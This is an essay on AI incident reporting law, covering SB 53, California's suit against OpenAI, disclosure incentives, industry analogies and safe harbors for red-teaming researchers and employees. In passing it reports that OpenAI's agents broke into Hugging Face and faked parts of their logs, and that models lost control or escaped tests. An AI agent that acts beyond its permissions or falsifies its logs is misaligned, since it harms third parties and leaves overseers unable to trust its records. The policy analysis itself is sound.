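Smalley (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. A court would have to find 400 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one unreported incident. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and created a framework for disclosing more incidents. It also said the lawsuit unfairly singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

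If Bonta wins, developers will have a stronger reason to prevent such incidents and to describe their safeguards accurately. The effect on voluntary disclosure is less clear, because a company may decide that prosecutors could use a detailed public account in a lawsuit against it.

### Missing counts and little enforcement

No state or EU agency seems to have published a count of the incident reports it has received from AI developers. California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce a summary every year from January 1, 2027, with anonymised and combined figures that leave out trade secrets and security details. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers overlooked incidents or that they chose not to report them.

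Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had already objected in its brief *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their own safety commitments without a systematic way to verify compliance. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), describes the law more optimistically as a first step that can produce evidence for better policies, but also calls for California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

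SB 53 has apparently led to no penalties so far. In February 2026, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI disputed the claim (Fortune (2026)).

### Federal efforts to override state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply with California's SB 53 unless a court blocks it or a valid federal rule overrides it.

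Mission Local reported in the autumn that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, told the site that he still preferred federal regulation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both that bill and SB 53, believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the earlier bill, but the company now wants California to strengthen SB 53.

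SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of its own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. The developer would then not have to report to California, but breaking the federal rule would violate state law. New York's Act has a similar option. Neither provision would protect the state laws if Congress passed a weaker national standard and barred states from going further.

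## Penalties for silence and protection for those who report

A company that files an incident report may be giving evidence to people who will sue it. California's November 2026 lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's own statements, including its count of more than 80 losses of control. OpenAI also admitted that it learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the victim, which the California Attorney General treats as a sign of "alarming gaps" in OpenAI's monitoring.

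OpenAI does not seem to have made these statements in an SB 53 report, but such a report could contain similar admissions, and other AI companies have now seen how a state can use them. However, California also complained that OpenAI had told it too little, so staying silent is risky.

### When disclosure pays

Let d be the chance that someone uncovers a concealed incident, and F the fine for concealing it. For a company that cares only about money, disclosure pays only if

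d × F > the added liability that disclosure brings.

Suppose, with invented odds, that a company has a 10% chance (d) of being fined for silence and that the fine (F) is $1 million, the maximum in California. The expected fine is then $100,000. If disclosure adds a 10% chance of a $5 million judgment, it costs the company $500,000 on average, so silence is cheaper by $400,000.

A legislature could make disclosure pay by changing any one of three numbers:

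| Number | In the example | Disclosure pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 10% | Above 50% |
| Fine | $1 million | Above $5 million |
| Added chance of the judgment | 10% | Below 2% |

Smaller changes to the chance of detection, the fine and the added chance of a judgment could also make disclosure less expensive than silence. With a 20% chance of detection, a $2 million fine and a 5% added chance of a $5 million judgment, the expected fine for silence is $400,000, while disclosure adds $250,000 in expected liability.

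Better detection is not enough if the liability added by reporting is larger than the fine for silence. A company that expects disclosure to cost it $2 million will not report to avoid a $1 million fine, even if it is certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine for the most capable models is high enough to avoid this problem in most cases. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a 10% chance of the full fine is an expected cost of $60 million.

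Disclosure can also add less liability than it first appears to, because a company that hides an incident may be sued anyway if the incident is exposed, and a jury may then punish the cover-up as well. Suppose a hidden incident has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would bring a 50% chance of a $10 million judgment. Silence then carries $500,000 in expected damages, the same as disclosure, and the $100,000 expected fine for silence makes disclosure cheaper.

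Fear of lawsuits can also stop a company from learning what went wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes how companies suppress the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites cyber insurance as an example and predicts the same for AI.

### Pilots' reports to NASA

Other industries have used different combinations of penalties and protection.

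| US system | Who reports | Compulsory | Protection | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Mostly pilots and cabin crew | No | Waiver of most penalties for unintended violations | 106,087 reports in 2023 |
| Patient safety organisations | Hospitals and doctors | No | Courts generally can't use the reports | No complete national count |
| Medical-device reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Yes | A report is not an admission of fault | More than 2 million a year |
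| Automated-vehicle crash reports | Manufacturers and operators | Yes | None comparable | 130 crashes of automated vehicles in roughly the first 10 months |

The aviation system grew out of a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

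The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, agreed to fund a reporting system but asked NASA to run it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

The system opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what someone gains by reporting their own mistake. The FAA can still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if:

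- the violation was unintentional;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years;
- they sent NASA a report within 10 days.

NASA removes the sender's identifying details from each aviation safety report it receives, returns the part of the form with the sender's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. FAA regulations also forbid the FAA to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

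A report therefore adds very little liability, and the waiver lets a pilot who files avoid the expected fine, d × F. Pilots have the strongest reason to report a mistake when they suspect that air traffic control noticed it.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge the markings on a stretch of pavement that pilots could mistake for a taxiway. NASA says the reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against cockpit distractions during critical parts of a flight.

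NASA does not verify the reports sent to its Aviation Safety Reporting System, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and it has no power to order repairs. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, having fallen from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when airlines cut flights during the pandemic. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Hospitals and medical devices

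Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a specialised patient safety organisation, and a patient who sues generally can't obtain that analysis or use it in court. The protection does not cover the patient's medical record, so the patient can still use it to prove what happened.

Legal protection did not solve the problem of under-reporting. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often did not regard the harm as something to report, which fear of a lawsuit can't explain. An AI developer's engineers could also fail to recognise incidents as reportable. By 2019 more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and most of those found it useful, but that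 is not evidence that patients became safer.

Courts have also disagreed with hospitals about which documents the Act protects. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. A law that protects voluntary AI reports could lead to the same dispute if a developer also has to report the incident to a state.

Medical-device makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), generally within 30 days, when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. The FDA uses the reports to identify faults that may need a warning or a recall.

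In 1986 the investigative arm of Congress found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the medical device problems that occurred in hospitals. The more serious the problem, the less likely a hospital was to report it. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals, as well as manufacturers, to report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA now receives far more reports, but the total still can't show how often a device fails, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported or, in many cases, how often people use the device.

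In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 to an FDA database that the public could not see. Doctors who searched the public database for a device could therefore miss most of its known failures. The FDA then ended the confidential reporting programme and released the data.

### Cruise's incomplete crash reports

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. In 2023 a company had one day to file a first report and had to update it on the tenth day.

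On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise described the crash to NHTSA the next morning but did not mention the dragging. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, employees tried to show officials a video during the call, but technical problems kept the crucial part from playing. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise supplied the full video that day, before it filed its written report. Neither that report nor the ten-day update mentioned the dragging, which Cruise first described in a report on November 3.

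According to SFist (2024), a San Francisco news site, NHTSA said it discovered the omission by watching the video. A short written account can leave out the most important fact, so a regulator needs the original records to check it. For an AI incident, these would include the model's activity logs. The developer would have to store the logs where the model can't change them, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs during the Hugging Face break-in.

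Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a separate criminal fine of $500,000. It also accepted a three-year agreement under which prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke the terms. In the settlement with NHTSA, Cruise said it had reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them.

A different penalty probably cost Cruise much more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on October 24, 2023, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. A regulator that can stop a company from operating can punish concealment severely without a large fine. Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for investigating itself and publishing the findings, which made late disclosure less damaging to the company than continued silence.

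NHTSA's first release of crash data, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, 273 of them Teslas. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, so the company knew about crashes that other manufacturers may have missed. The totals also did not account for miles driven, so they could not show which cars were safer. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required the company to report its mileage in each zip code. An AI regulator would similarly need to know how much each developer uses and monitors its models before comparing their incident counts.

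### Shielding the report but not the facts

Several proposals would apply aviation's approach to incident reporting to AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses the researcher Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability and create independent investigators. It warns that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends that India protect companies from liability for reports they make in good faith.

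Governments can also protect people who are required to report, as they do in aviation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to an EU aviation regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment, and suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes confidentiality as an incentive to report. California's SB 53 exempts developers' reports from public-records requests but does not bar their use as evidence in court.

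Anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because hundreds of thousands of people can send reports to NASA, while only a handful of companies train the largest models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests sorting reports into broad categories, each containing enough reports to hide the sender. But a category might contain only one report from this small group, and other engineers could often guess where it came from.

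NASA's waiver also protects individuals whose careers depend on a licence, while an AI incident law mainly concerns companies. An AI version could accept confidential reports directly from engineers, who may know about a problem before their employer decides whether it meets a legal definition.

The main objection to protecting incident reports is that a careless company could escape responsibility by disclosing an incident and then arguing that its victims can't use anything it disclosed. Supporters can reply that the law can protect the report without protecting the facts in it. US law already does this after plane crashes. A person suing an airline can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but can use the wreckage, the witnesses and the investigators' factual findings.

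This reply is weaker for AI, because the developer may hold all the evidence. A crash leaves wreckage, and a patient has a medical record, but a model's escape from a test may leave traces only in the company's logs. A law that protects reports would therefore also have to make developers preserve those logs and allow courts to order their release. The law could also require developers to notify anyone harmed, who might not otherwise know they had grounds to sue. It could exclude crimes and deliberate violations from protection, as NASA's system does.

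### The legal risks of testing a model

Protection for reports makes disclosure less risky, and outsiders can make a concealed problem more likely to be found. But most outsiders need an account to test an AI developer's model, which gives the developer considerable power over them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of the testing that reveals flaws, such as attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

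Researchers have reportedly lost accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. The artist Reid Southen repeatedly lost access to Midjourney, an image generator, after showing that it reproduced copyrighted film images. Midjourney did not refund his subscriptions, and it updated its terms to threaten legal action against users who tried to infringe copyright.

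Longpre and colleagues drew many of their observations from informal conversations with people who had chosen to test AI models. They acknowledge that this leaves out anyone too worried to start, so the evidence can't show how much research the rules prevent. It does suggest that researchers adapt to the risk. Many chose Meta's Llama because they could download and test it without an account that Meta could close.

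Testers may also face a lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids access to a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, which makes it harder to sue someone only for breaking a website's terms. But when The New York Times later sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing. It also may not cover a tester who looks for racial bias or dangerous medical advice, because those are not security flaws in the usual sense.

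#### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, but the government can grant exemptions every three years. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Jonathan Weiss sought an exemption for research into bias in generative AI.

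The Copyright Office recommended against it, mainly because it thought that researchers probably did not need it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considers three possible locks:

1. **Accounts.** A banned researcher who opens a new account still logs in with a valid password. Most courts that have considered the question do not treat this as bypassing a lock, even if it breaks the terms of service.
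2. **Limits on the number of requests.** A researcher who slows down to stay within the limit is complying with it.
3. **Safeguards in the model.** The model processes a cleverly worded prompt in the same way as any other prompt, so the wording does not disable a lock.

The Office concluded that the barrier was the developer's control over its service rather than Section 1201. An exemption would not have required Midjourney to restore Southen's account, and it could have backfired by implying that testing outside the exemption was illegal. The Office also wanted evidence that Section 1201 had deterred particular projects, but found none in the material it received.

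The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, supported an exemption. It agreed with the Copyright Office about accounts and request limits but argued that a prompt can bypass a lock if it makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. The Copyright Office's interpretation does not bind courts, so a court could adopt either view. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls the decision a partial win for researchers but notes that they still lack clear legal protection. For example, breaking encryption to study a model for bias probably remains illegal. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions for new exemptions in the next round were due in August 2026.

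### Researcher safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues propose a researcher safe harbor consisting of two voluntary promises by AI developers. In the first, a developer would agree not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under computer-crime law and waive conflicting terms of service. In the second, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer a fair appeal if it did. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, so the developer would not choose who evaluates its models.

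Neither promise from a company would bind prosecutors. A tester who deliberately gets a model to produce child abuse images may commit a crime, even if the developer has authorised the test. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for such tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) makes the case for protection to policymakers, noting that Congress has encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research.

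According to a summary of the 2024 paper by Stanford HAI, a research institute, none of seven leading developers gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research but reserved the right to decide who had acted in good faith, so researchers who followed the rules could not be sure the company would agree that they had.

OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. No law required this, which shows that developers can respond to criticism without a legal threat. But because the promise rests only on OpenAI's own policy, the company could also withdraw it.

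In early 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, launched a standard promise that companies can adopt to protect AI research. According to HackerOne, companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* adds that these companies promise not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else sues. The promise is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide may be the least likely to adopt it.

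CyberScoop also describes what OpenAI and Anthropic offered at that time. OpenAI selected outside testers from applicants and could decide which of them to use for each project. Some worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's rules required security researchers to notify the company before revealing a flaw to anyone else. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. A short delay can prevent misuse while the company fixes the flaw, but a rule without a deadline gives it little reason to hurry.

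There seem to be no comparable public figures on how many flaw reports AI developers receive, how many they confirm or how long they take to fix the flaws. Longpre and colleagues heard that the chance of getting any response varied dramatically between companies, and that researchers with contacts inside a company seemed to get better access. These accounts suggest that whether a flaw report succeeds may depend on who sends it, as it does for takedown requests, but they don't include response rates that could test this.

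### Employees who report

Employees can discover incidents that outside testers cannot see. California already protected workers who told the government about what they reasonably believed to be a violation of the law. That protection did not cover an AI engineer who feared a disaster but could not name a law the company had broken.

SB 53 partly fills the gap by forbidding developers of the largest models to punish certain employees for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports and send whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

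SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson or an outside contractor who sees the same evidence would have to rely on other laws. The danger must also meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. An employee who wanted to warn officials about a user like the Tumbler Ridge shooter would probably not qualify. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to newspapers, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's internal debate over the shooter.

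European protection is broader in some ways. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former employees, and it protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. But the report must concern a breach of the Act, whereas SB 53 also covers reports of dangers that don't involve breaking any law.

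These protections can greatly increase the chance of detection. Suppose that 20 employees know about a concealed incident and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one of them does is 64%, above the 50% needed for disclosure to cost the company less than silence in the earlier example. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance to 1%, the combined chance falls to 18%, and silence is cheaper again. A company could also reduce the risk of detection by telling fewer employees about each incident, but that would make the cause harder to find and fix.
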